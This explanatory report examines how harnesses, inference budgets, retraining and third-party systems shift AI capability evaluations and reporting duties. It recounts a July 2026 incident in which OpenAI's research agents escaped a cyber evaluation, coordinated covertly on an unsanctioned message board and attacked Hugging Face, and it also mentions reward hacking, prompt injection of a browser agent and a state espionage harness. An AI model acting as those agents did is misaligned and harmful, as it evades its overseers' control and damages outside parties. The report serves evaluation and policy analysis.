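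The effect also appears in AISI's estimates of *time horizons*, which measure how long a task would take a skilled person if a model has a given chance of completing it. At an 80% chance of success, AISI puts the horizon for frontier models on its main cyber suite at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A twentyfold budget thus gives a sevenfold horizon, or about 2.8 doublings. AISI had estimated that horizons at the lower budget doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate,

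$$\log_2\left(\tfrac{14}{2}\right) \times 4.7 \approx 13 \text{ months},$$

so someone with 50 million tokens per task could already do what the low-budget test would not detect for about another year. The lag would be shorter on a faster trend, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the 4.7-month estimate. The 14-hour figure is also soft. The suite's longest task takes 12 hours, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more.

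AISI had good reason to keep the lower limit, which makes models comparable over time. Without it, the newest models solved so many tasks that AISI could not calculate a horizon. But a fixed limit can distort the comparison, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Over the past year, the estimated trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance as a curve against token budget and comparing models across the same wide range of budgets.

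More tokens do not always help. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined agents asked to improve other models through further training. On a set of school maths problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the agent's budget, and the remaining roughly 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On harder tasks, agents used extra tokens to refine their starting strategy but did not find a better one. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), two open-weight models answered 60 competition maths problems, and their accuracy began to fall after about 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Those models lacked the tool feedback that a cyber agent gets, so the result doesn't contradict AISI's. But it does mean that testers can't assume gains will continue just because a curve is still rising.

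### One long run or several

A user with a large budget can also divide it among separate attempts. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, studied when that works better. They ran four coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on 14 open-ended problems whose solutions are scored numerically. Each agent had five sessions per problem, each with a target of 100 million tokens. Because the scoring scales differ between problems, the researchers compared solutions in pairs and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players.

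Their yardstick is a set of independent attempts from which the user keeps the best. Compare the best of $n$ attempts with the best of $m$. All $n + m$ attempts have the same chance of being the best overall, so the odds that it comes from the group of $n$ are $n$ to $m$. On the Elo scale, those odds correspond to a difference of

$$400 \log_{10}\left(\frac{n}{m}\right).$$

Ten times as many attempts therefore add 400 points on any problem. An agent that gains fewer than 400 points from ten times as many tokens would do better to start again.

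Several agents beat the reference rate early in a session, when they could build on their own work. Their gains then slowed, and by the largest budgets every agent had fallen below that rate with all the problems pooled. On a packing puzzle, the researchers split 100 million tokens among three sessions, basing the split on the point where gains had slowed to the reference rate. The best result was 264 points above that of a single long session and 355 above that of ten short ones. A 264-point lead means winning about 82% of comparisons. This is one result on one problem, and the best split will vary.

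McFadyen and colleagues likewise found that separate attempts helped most on question-and-answer benchmarks and least on tasks where an agent builds up work in a persistent environment and loses that work when it starts again. Two tests with the same total budget can therefore give different scores depending on how the budget is divided, and a report that gives only the number of tokens omits this information. Users who spread the budget over many attempts may also be harder to detect from the length of any one run, which matters for proposals to have cloud providers monitor computation.

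### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped a cybersecurity evaluation, also involved large-scale coordination between agents. OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but they found a way to communicate and eventually attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, describes efforts that agents coordinated over several days.

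Unlike Anthropic and Google, OpenAI had not set up a lead agent to divide the work or reviewers to check it. Agents in separate sandboxes became a group once they had a shared place to write. Goemans and colleagues had warned in June that widespread deployment could create a "collective capability" that nobody can predict from a model alone. Their warning was about interactions across a whole economy, but this group formed inside one company's evaluation.

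A test of one agent could have measured some of the factors behind the attack, such as the agent's hacking skill and whether it would try to leave its sandbox or cheat on the evaluation. A tester could also have shown it a board full of invented messages to see whether it would respond. The result would have depended on the harness, as OpenAI's later comparison of its production and research harnesses suggests. It might also have varied from run to run, since around 500 of the agents that exchanged messages did not join the attack.

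Testing a single agent could not have shown how fast a discovery would spread through hundreds of agents, how they would divide the work, or how many would join once the attack was under way. Measuring these group properties requires a test with many agents and a channel between them. The incident does not show how much the channel itself added, because there was no comparison group of 1,200 agents with the same total budget but no message board. The effects of coordination and computation are therefore as hard to separate here as in the maths results.

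## How developers test for capability that others will add

A developer can test a model in a strong harness, with tools and a large inference budget, and report what the combination can do. This is the main defence of model-level reporting. If the developer's tests come close to what outsiders will achieve later, a report on the model covers most of the systems people build on it, and nobody needs to report on each system separately. The defence therefore depends on how thoroughly the developer elicits the model's capabilities.

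### From a threat to a score

An evaluator first decides whose efforts the test should imitate. Goemans and colleagues consider a model's absolute ceiling increasingly hard to determine, and they report that developers are turning to the narrower question of what an actor with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. A novice with a subscription and a free weekend calls for a different test from a state hacking group with months and a large computing budget. The choice of actor determines the harness, the tools and the inference budget, so readers need to know it to interpret the score.

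The evaluator builds or borrows a harness and makes sure that refusals don't hide what the model can do. A model that declines to write an exploit fails the task whether or not it could have written one. For some tests in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version of the model, post-trained to answer requests that the released version would refuse.

The next step is to tune the model or its harness on practice tasks, called the development set. Guidelines from METR (2024) keep these separate from the test tasks that count towards the score. The team runs the model on the practice tasks, finds the main causes of failure, improves the harness or trains the model further, and tries again. Tuning on the test tasks would make the score overstate how well the model handles new tasks.

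METR's guidelines treat failures differently depending on their cause. Evaluators should patch *spurious* failures wherever they appear, even in the final test. For *real bottlenecks*, they should make a good-faith effort to fix them on the practice tasks, then leave any remaining failures unpatched. For cases in between, which METR calls *tradeoffs*, evaluators can either patch the failures during the test or try to fix at least the five most important types beforehand and count the rest as real.

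Whether an evaluator treats a failure as spurious can change the result. In the harness PI, for instance, some runs stalled because a command never returned. An evaluator who classed these stalls as spurious would add a time limit and report a higher score. Adding the limit would be the right choice in a test for misuse, because an attacker could do the same just as easily.

For the final run, an example protocol from METR (2024) gives each test task its own token budget and a suitable number of attempts, then combines the scores. It bases its safeguard recommendations on the combined score and on how fast scores have been rising.

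After a test, the evaluator estimates what capability it missed. Reading failed runs can reveal a broken tool or a badly worded instruction. The evaluator can also recalculate the score at smaller token budgets, counting every run that had not finished within the smaller budget as a failure. If the score is still rising at the full budget, a larger one might raise it further.

METR presented this level of elicitation as a compromise between safety and cost. It hoped that a small, experienced team with a working set-up could do it within a month, whereas outsiders can keep working on elicitation for as long as the model remains available.

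### METR's harnesses against Claude Code and Codex

Evaluators' harnesses could also be weaker than the products people use. METR takes most of its time-horizon measurements in two general-purpose harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a plain agent loop. Before each action in Triframe, one subagent suggests a strategy, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals so that the harness can carry out the best one. METR has not optimised either harness for a particular family of models, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned Claude Code and Codex for their own models.

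METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex. METR modified the commercial harnesses slightly to show agents how many tokens they had left and to retry failed connections. Where a commercial harness did much worse than METR's own, METR read the runs to check whether its adapter was at fault. In some cases the scoring code had rejected correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and METR rescored them.

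To see how much of the difference between harnesses could be due to chance, METR resampled its results many times and recalculated the horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, about what a coin toss would give. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors METR's harness but is not statistically significant. Earlier trials with three other models had not shown major improvements from the commercial harnesses either.

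Claude Code might have needed more tokens than ReAct. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens in both scaffolds, and its score in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by the end of that budget. When METR raised the budget to 32 million, the preliminary time horizon estimate barely changed.

Some failures reflected the products' intended use. People usually check in on Codex and Claude Code as they run, but METR's tasks run unattended. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering more help, although no user was present. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, recognised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thinks that more prompting against giving up early could help moderately. It also acknowledges that GPT-5-Codex, a related model, might do much better in Codex than GPT-5 did, but doubts that this would more than double the time horizon.

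These results are good evidence against the complaint that METR's harnesses are far behind commercial ones, and they agree with Liu and Han's finding that finished products usually differ by only a few points. They are weaker evidence against moderate gains, because time horizons are imprecise. In a separate report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR put the horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Also, neither Claude Code nor Codex is a harness built over months for a single purpose, such as finding flaws in a particular kind of software.

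### Adding a safety buffer

Even a well-run test gives only a lower bound on what people will eventually get the model to do. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues recommended testing with the best enhancements available and then considering a *safety buffer*, which means introducing safeguards at a capability level below the one considered dangerous. Later improvements to the harness could then make the model more capable without immediately making it dangerous.

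Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and considered the capability threshold met if the model passed at least half the tasks. On a ten-task test, a model that solved five tasks once in every ten attempts and never solved the other five would meet the threshold with an average success rate of only 5%.

A low pass mark accounts well for users who retry a task. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, seven attempts give about a 52% chance of at least one success. But a low pass mark doesn't help when the tested set-up can't do the task at all. With a cap of 10 million tokens, the success rate on AISI's simulated network attack would have been zero, so a 10% pass mark would have been no more useful than a 90% one. Adding a missing tool can also raise a success rate from zero to a substantial level. A buffer based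 on success rates therefore needs partial credit, or easier tasks that show how close the model is to succeeding.

It is also unclear how large a buffer should be. Davidson and colleagues suspected that enhancements bring diminishing returns when combined, but had too little data to test this. They called for research on whether the total gain has a ceiling and how fast it grows, since both would help set the buffer. METR also published a short report outlining research that could inform such a "safety margin". In the later comparisons of harnesses, gains varied widely with the model and the task, so a single buffer for every model and task would be too small in some cases and needlessly strict in others.

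In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR built in a margin by aggressively extrapolating the trend in time horizons over the next six months. It concluded that further development would pose a low risk of AI greatly speeding up AI research, or of AI copying itself and operating beyond human control. The extrapolation mainly allows for newer models, although it would also cover some improvement in harnesses. METR could not rule out a sudden break in the trend.

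Six months may not be enough if the original test used a small token budget. On AISI's cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens improved performance about as much as 13 months of progress would. The comparison is only rough because METR's tasks are different, but it shows that a margin can't be judged without knowing how thoroughly the evaluator elicited the model. Here, readers must partly trust the developer, because METR relied on OpenAI's statements about elicitation and other matters as well as on its own results. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish the report.

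### A system card for a product

Developers usually publish their test results in a system card, which often focuses on the model despite its name. OpenAI's July 2025 card for ChatGPT agent is closer to a report on a deployed system. The product combined a new model with a web browser, a terminal for running code and connections to a user's accounts, such as Google Drive.

The card describes permissions that would be irrelevant in a report on the model alone. At launch, the terminal had only limited network access, and OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory so that malicious web pages couldn't trick the agent into leaking it. On sensitive sites such as online banks, the agent paused if the user stopped watching. OpenAI said it might revisit several of these restrictions.

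Testing the product also revealed abilities that came from its tools. Eight members of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a helpful-only version through the ChatGPT website. They found it roughly equal to OpenAI's earlier model o3 on tasks that didn't depend much on finding and combining sources, but better on those that did. It correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that required a thorough literature search, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the gap probably exaggerates the overall difference. But the product's tools would be expected to improve this skill, which SecureBio considered particularly useful to a malicious actor.

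OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which its framework requires stronger safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this was OpenAI's first product with that classification, which it took to mean that the model can give novices meaningful help with known threats. According to the system card, however, OpenAI had no definitive evidence of such help and made the decision as a precaution, because earlier models were already close to the threshold and this one was slightly better. The decision worked like a safety buffer, although OpenAI justified it by the steady rise in capability, not by harnesses that others might build. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside review, points out that OpenAI's case for releasing the system now depended on its safeguards.

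The hacking tests show how much detail a card can give about the harness and the budget. The model had a standard set of hacking tools on a Linux machine and a harness that let it run commands. OpenAI made 16 attempts at each of more than 100 challenges and reported *pass@12*, the share of challenges solved at least once in 12 attempts. It also built a simulated network of a small online retailer and ran 30 trials in each of three conditions. No model completed the attack when given only the goal and a login key, or when given hints, but the models succeeded most of the time when given part of the solution code. Comparing the three conditions gives readers some idea of how much outside help the models would need to complete the attack. The card still describes the results as likely lower bounds, because more scaffolding or better elicitation could raise them substantially.

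Yet even the tests in this card often measured something other than the product. OpenAI focused on hacking results without browsing so that published solutions wouldn't inflate the scores, but a criminal using the product would have had the browser. The test of how well training helped the model resist malicious instructions on web pages also measured only the model's behaviour, without the product's other defences. The card's results for o3 show how much a tool can affect reported figures. On tests of factual accuracy, o3 did better in this card than in its own, because its own card had reported results without browsing.

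A product can also change during testing. Partway through SecureBio's work, ChatGPT agent apparently stopped running long chains of searches and began answering after a single short step. Its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's. SecureBio noticed the change, but a less attentive tester might have concluded that the product was no better than the older model.

A product can keep changing after its card is published. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI agents, later listed GPT-5.1 and several other models as available in the product. For GPT-5, OpenAI returned to a card that focused on two named models, and also treated one of them as High in biology and chemistry. To learn what ChatGPT agent could do by then, a reader would have needed the product's card for the tools and restrictions and a model's card for the newer weights. Neither card would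 necessarily have described the newer weights in combination with those tools and restrictions.

### How the harness affects safety results

A harness can change what an agent is inclined to do as well as what it can do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's research agents, which had been working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. In preliminary follow-up tests on those tasks, OpenAI found that using a production harness and the production system prompt (the standing instructions it gives the model in its products) could reduce the tendency to compromise out-of-scope systems more than a hundredfold.

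The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the software from the effect of the instructions. The baseline used short, generic prompts of the kind OpenAI gives research models, whereas the instructions in Codex encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. Those instructions may account for much of the drop. The report is also inconsistent about which product was tested, naming the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the Codex harness in another.

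OpenAI gives the result as a ratio, so the number of remaining incidents could still be large. If a model went out of scope in 20% of runs before the change, a hundredfold reduction would leave 0.2%, or 200 incidents in every 100,000 runs. The wording "can drop" also suggests that the reduction may not have been this large in every case.

ExploitGym may be unusual. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their unsanctioned message board came from that group. Agents that can't solve a task have more reason to look for a way around it, so the effect of a production harness could be quite different in everyday work.

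The production harness also protects only the people who use it. A company that builds its own harness on the same model may write instructions closer to the short research prompts than to OpenAI's, though OpenAI could still block dangerous requests sent through its service. An attacker would leave out any instruction to stay within bounds. A developer therefore needs to test the model in a permissive harness to learn what someone could do by misusing it, and in the production harness to learn how its own product is likely to behave. Reporting only the second result would make the model look safer than it is in other harnesses.

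### Retesting after release

Testing before release can't easily account for harnesses that don't yet exist. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex harness around Claude Code in autumn 2025. Anthropic could test Claude in its own product, but it could not have tried every harness that a well-resourced group might build in secret.

A developer can test a model with more reasoning tokens than an ordinary customer can use on one task. In the ExploitGym evaluation, OpenAI gave some agents far more than its products allow. But a developer would struggle to match a state that runs thousands of attempts, or the combined efforts of all its users. Larger token budgets can also make the test more dangerous. OpenAI found that agents could become more likely to join the message board and the attack on Hugging Face as they used more reasoning tokens,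 so stronger elicitation also requires stronger containment.

Developers can reply that testing doesn't have to end at release. Goemans and colleagues propose reassessing deployed models when new techniques appear. A developer could watch benchmark leaderboards, code repositories, research papers and social media for harnesses that outperform its own. It could also exchange information about threats with other organisations, then rerun its dangerous-capability tests with the most promising methods. Once someone publishes a better harness, the developer can usually use it too.

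Retesting works well for public harnesses around models that the developer hosts. If a retest finds a dangerous ability, the developer can restrict a feature, limit how often people use it or withdraw the model. Davidson and colleagues add that a developer who monitors what users send and receive could notice and stop risky enhancements, which might reduce the need for a large safety buffer. The developer still has to find the technique, run the tests and act before someone causes harm. A method that first appears on a coding leaderboard may not look relevant to hacking or biology.

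Private harnesses are harder to detect, because a group that wants to misuse a model has no reason to submit its harness to a leaderboard. Developers might detect the group's activity by monitoring their own service, but not through retesting alone. Forecasting could help with some of the remaining uncertainty. Goemans and colleagues think it is most promising for inference gains, where researchers have begun to find regular relationships between computation and performance. They expect it to work less well for new harnesses and hardly at all for restricted assets, and they think it is currently hard to base safety decisions on forecasts.

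Retesting helps least once a developer has published a model's weights. The developer can still use a new result to warn defenders and inform its next release, but it can't recall the copies or impose new limits on people who run them on their own machines. It therefore has to allow for later improvements before it releases the weights.

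## Systems built by third parties

The amount of later improvement a developer has to allow for depends on who builds on its model and what they can change. A builder who uses a model through its developer's online service can write any harness for it but can't alter the weights unless the developer sells fine-tuning. A builder who downloads open weights can retrain them freely.

### What builders can change and what developers can see

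A developer that hosts its model receives everything a builder's harness puts into the context, including tool results. It doesn't receive the harness's code, so it may not know how the harness selects or uses the model's answers. If the builder pays for fine-tuning, the developer normally runs the training, so it can inspect the training examples and test the modified model. If the builder downloads open weights, the developer doesn't see how the model is retrained or used unless someone reports it.

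The table shows how this applies to the main groups of downstream developers, the companies and people who build on or modify someone else's model.

| Builder | What it usually changes | What the model's developer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Coding-product firm | The harness; some firms also retrain open weights | Requests to a hosted model, but little of what happens to a retrained copy |
| Business platform and its customers | The harness, connected data and permissions | Requests, but often not the end customer or the result |
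| Security firm | The harness and its tools, sometimes with fine-tuning | Requests that may look like an attacker's |
| Open-source project | A harness that anyone can copy, often with a choice of models | The public code, and requests from users of its hosted model |
| Individual | The harness, sometimes with models from several companies | Only the requests sent to its own model |
| Criminal or state group | The harness, or open weights in private | Requests through its service, if it recognises them |

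Security work shows that many third parties can build agent systems. Goemans and colleagues list several that help find software flaws, including a multi-agent design from the security research group DarkNavy and a retrieval-based system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent built on another company's model creates two regulated objects, whose providers may be different companies.

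Third-party use of open-weight models is the hardest to track. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to track. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Airbnb uses models from Alibaba in customer support and that DoorDash has deployed several families of Chinese models. The committees want to restrict such models, so they have reason to stress the problem. Their finding is still plausible, since a company can run a downloaded model on its own machines without telling anyone.

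### What builders publish about safety

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, recorded what the makers of 30 prominent agents disclose. They started with 95 candidates and kept those that were on public sale or free to use by the end of 2025, needed little set-up, and could carry out general tasks with limited supervision. Each agent also had to attract a lot of public interest or come from a large or prominent developer. The final list has 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks.

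The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, and a second researcher checked every entry. They did not test the agents. Companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but they gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

The researchers found no published internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four agents had a system card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count comes from the paper's main findings, though one passage gives it as two. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make these agents and train the models they run on. No company in the index that relied on someone else's model had published a system card for its agent.

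Most of the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a customer can usually look up the model's card, but it won't describe the builder's tools and permissions. Perplexity's browser agent Comet, for example, carries out tasks without pausing for approval, and Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation, external testing or benchmark results for it. In 2025, security researchers found that Comet could treat malicious text on a web page as a command. A model's developer could test for that weakness in general, but the damage depends on what the browser lets the agent access.

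Responsibility can be divided among even more parties. HubSpot's Breeze lets a business create agents by filling in templates, and the agents run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't anticipate every way its customers will use the agents, and the customers can't inspect the models' underlying behaviour. An outside firm tested Breeze's security, but HubSpot has published neither the method nor the results.

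These counts measure disclosure, and a company may have run tests it never published. They are also weak evidence of frontier capability. An agent that updates sales records may have no safety report and still add nothing to what its model can do. Only 9 of the 30 agents had published capability benchmarks, so the index can't show how many outperform their models. It also excludes private systems and tools made only for coding or another single field, so it leaves out Cursor and most security products. These are more likely than a sales assistant to extend a model's hacking capabilities.

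### One person's system on ARC-AGI-2

Johan Land, an independent researcher, used other companies' models to build a system that was tested on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed. On 3 February 2026, ARC Prize announced a verified score of 72.9% for Land's system, the highest on its leaderboard at the time.

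*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a harness that collects up to 29 candidate solutions per puzzle: 21 from GPT-5.2, seven from Gemini 3 and one from Claude Opus 4.5. Some candidates come from a text version of the grids, some from a picture, and some from a program that the model writes. If the early candidates agree, the harness skips the more expensive ones.

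The harness then gives GPT-5.2 the full reasoning behind every candidate in three separate calls. Each call ranks the two most likely answers, and the harness adds up the points to choose its guesses. Land designed this step for hard puzzles, where the most common answer is often wrong. On the public puzzles, the step got 7 more of the 167 test grids right than a majority vote would have, and accounted for 13% of the total cost.

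The table compares Land's result with other entries on the leaderboard that day.

| System | Builder | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land's system | Land | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, high effort | OpenAI | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Harness around Gemini 3 Pro | Poetiq | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2, extra-high effort | OpenAI | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (preview) | Google | 45.1% | $77.16 |
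| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 37.6% | $2.40 |

Land's system beat GPT-5.2, the model that did most of its work, by 20 points and cost about 20 times as much per puzzle. Part of the improvement is therefore an inference gain. But a large budget alone didn't guarantee a high score, since Deep Think cost twice as much as Land's system and scored 28 points less. Poetiq, another outside builder, also beat Deep Think, by 9 points and at 40% of the cost. (Land's abstract presents Poetiq's 54.0% as the score of Gemini 3 Pro alone, for which the leaderboard table has no entry.)

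The result doesn't seem to come from tuning the harness to known puzzles. Land tuned it on the public set, where it scored 76.1% in his own run, and it scored only about 3 points lower on puzzles he had never seen. The models were also at a disadvantage in the verified run because OpenAI's zero-data-retention mode disabled tool calls, so they could not run and correct their programs.

A report on any one of the three models would have missed this system, because the system combined products from three competitors. Google and Anthropic received only the requests for their own models' candidates. GPT-5.2 also received the other models' reasoning because it judged the candidates, but a developer that keeps no data can't later study how a customer's system worked.

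Land had worked out the method on earlier models during autumn 2025. He assembled the final version with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 in December and submitted it on the 15th. Third parties can therefore apply an existing harness to a new model soon after its release, which leaves the developer little time to find the same improvement first. Land writes that models released after his submission soon narrowed his system's lead at a fraction of the cost.

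### A state group's harness around Claude Code

In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 built a harness around Claude Code and used it for espionage. Goemans and colleagues cite Anthropic's report, whose title describes the operation as the first reported cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. The group needed only a product that Anthropic already sold, not Claude's weights.

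Because the group used Anthropic's model, Anthropic could monitor its requests and was able to disrupt the campaign. The case is good evidence that a capable attacker will build a harness for its own purposes. It is much weaker evidence of how much the harness helped, because there is no comparison with the same attackers using Claude Code as sold.

### Cursor's retraining of Kimi K2.5

A builder with open weights can go much further than either Land or the espionage group. In March 2026, Cursor released Composer 2, a coding model it made by retraining Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first continued Kimi's pretraining on a large dataset of mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks, with the same tools and harness that Cursor's customers use.

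Cursor did far more than lightly fine-tune the base model. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes Cursor's Lee Robinson as saying that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the compute used for the final model. By that estimate, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot had. This is well above the threshold in EU guidelines, which treat a modifier as the provider of a new model if it uses more than one-third of the original model's compute. Composer 2.5 followed in May and used the same base. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Cursor put its own share of that model's compute at 85%.

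The table gives scores before and after the retraining that produced Composer 2. CursorBench consists of tasks from the working sessions of Cursor's engineers. SWE-bench Multilingual tests bug fixing in several programming languages.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, as reported by Moonshot | Kimi K2.5, as tested by Cursor | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | none | 36.0% | 61.3% |
| Terminal-Bench | 50.8% | 47.3% | 61.7% |
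| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.0% | 65.1% | 73.7% |

The size of the gain depends heavily on which Kimi score is used as the baseline. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 beat Kimi by 8.6 points in Cursor's tests but by only 0.7 points if Moonshot's own figure is right. On Terminal-Bench, it gained at least 10.9 points with either baseline. The 25-point gain on CursorBench is the largest, but Cursor wrote that benchmark and trained the model to work in the harness that runs it.

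Cursor reports that the best result from several attempts improved during reinforcement learning along with the average. This suggests that Composer was learning to solve new tasks, as well as becoming more reliable at tasks Kimi could already solve occasionally. If retraining only improved reliability, Moonshot could have predicted much of the improvement by giving Kimi many attempts at each task. The evidence comes from Cursor's own tests, and more attempts might have produced some of the apparently new solutions earlier.

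Composer 2 caught up with frontier models on CursorBench, scoring a little higher than Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2%) and a little lower than GPT-5.4 (63.9%). *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Artificial Analysis, an outside benchmarking company, ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents.

Cursor warned that the synthetic tasks used in retraining made Composer 2.5 more prone to reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Moonshot's tests of Kimi could not have measured a tendency that Cursor's training introduced or strengthened.

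Cursor launched Composer 2 without naming its base model, so customers could not at first tell which model's documentation to consult. Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* reports that an outside developer found the name within hours, in an identifier in the service's responses. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot employees who examined the model. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Moonshot said Cursor had used Kimi under an authorised commercial arrangement, through the hosting company Fireworks AI. Cursor's technical report, published later in March, names Kimi, but its results are for coding benchmarks.

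SpaceX has since bought Cursor, completing the purchase in August. In November, Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reported that Cursor had told the House committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models. Cursor has also been training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, so it may soon be a model developer as well as a builder on other companies' models.

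### How often outsiders get ahead

Goemans and colleagues hold that most systems built on frontier models do not advance the frontier, but that some do. Cursor's technical report contains some evidence for the first half of that claim. It compares the scores of other companies' models in Cursor's harness with those their developers reported. There are nine such comparisons across the two public benchmarks, excluding Anthropic's models on Terminal-Bench, for which Cursor used leaderboard results from Claude Code instead of its own tests. The developer's score was higher in eight of the nine, by 1.7 to 12.5 points. The exception was GLM-5 on Terminal-Bench, which scored 3.4 points higher in Cursor's harness.

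Developers have a strong incentive to report their best set-up, and Cursor had less reason to tune its harness for rival models. OpenAI's safety filters also blocked a few Terminal-Bench tasks, which Cursor scored as failures. Even so, Cursor, a well-funded company whose main product is a coding harness, did not usually beat the scores developers had already published. This is consistent with METR's finding that Claude Code and Codex had no clear advantage over METR's own general-purpose harnesses.

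Land and Poetiq are evidence that third parties can outperform model developers, since both beat the developers' own entries on a public leaderboard. Cursor clearly surpassed Moonshot on Terminal-Bench, though not the best models from other companies. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often third parties outperform developers, because leaderboards draw attention to the winners, few commercial agents have published benchmark results, and attackers rarely publish anything. None of the successes with published scores was on a test of dangerous capabilities.

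The three exceptions differ from an ordinary business agent in ways a developer could look for, though three cases are too few to establish a rule. Land spent far more per task and combined rival models, Poetiq also paid for an expensive harness, and Cursor did more training than Moonshot had. A developer can match the larger budget in its own tests, but it would find it harder to try every combination with competitors' models, and harder still to repeat a retraining run that costs more than the original training.

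It is also unclear whether outsiders will be able to add more or less as models improve. Goemans and colleagues expect simple additions to matter less, but argue that complex systems with many agents and tools can gain more from a stronger model. Land expects his method to score higher with stronger models while its lead over the best single model shrinks. The two predictions are compatible if a complex system keeps improving but the model inside it improves faster. The lead of Land's method has narrowed quickly, which is consistent with that. Even a brief lead could matter for hacking, because an attacker only has to find a flaw before the software's makers fix it.

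## What current reporting laws attach to

Cursor retrained an open-weight model with more computation than the original developer had used, while Johan Land wrote software around rented models and trained nothing. Both systems outperformed the models they were built on. EU law could make Cursor responsible for a new model but would not make Land responsible for one, because the test is how much training a builder does.

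How much of a deployed system a reporting law covers depends on what triggers the duty to report, who must report, what the report must describe, and which changes require an update.

### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and for AI systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The broader definition of an AI system covers software that works with some autonomy and produces outputs that can influence its surroundings. The Act does not define an agent, but Nannini and colleagues show that an agent meets every part of the definition of a system. The harness is therefore part of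 the system, and the rules on systems apply to whoever puts it on the market.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commits developers that sign it to keeping this documentation up to date and giving relevant parts of it to companies that want to build the model into their own systems. The Act exempts many open-source models from these duties unless they pose systemic risk. These provisions don't require the companies building on a model to describe their harnesses to its developer.

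Providers of models with *systemic risk* must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Systemic risk comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely across the EU market. The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

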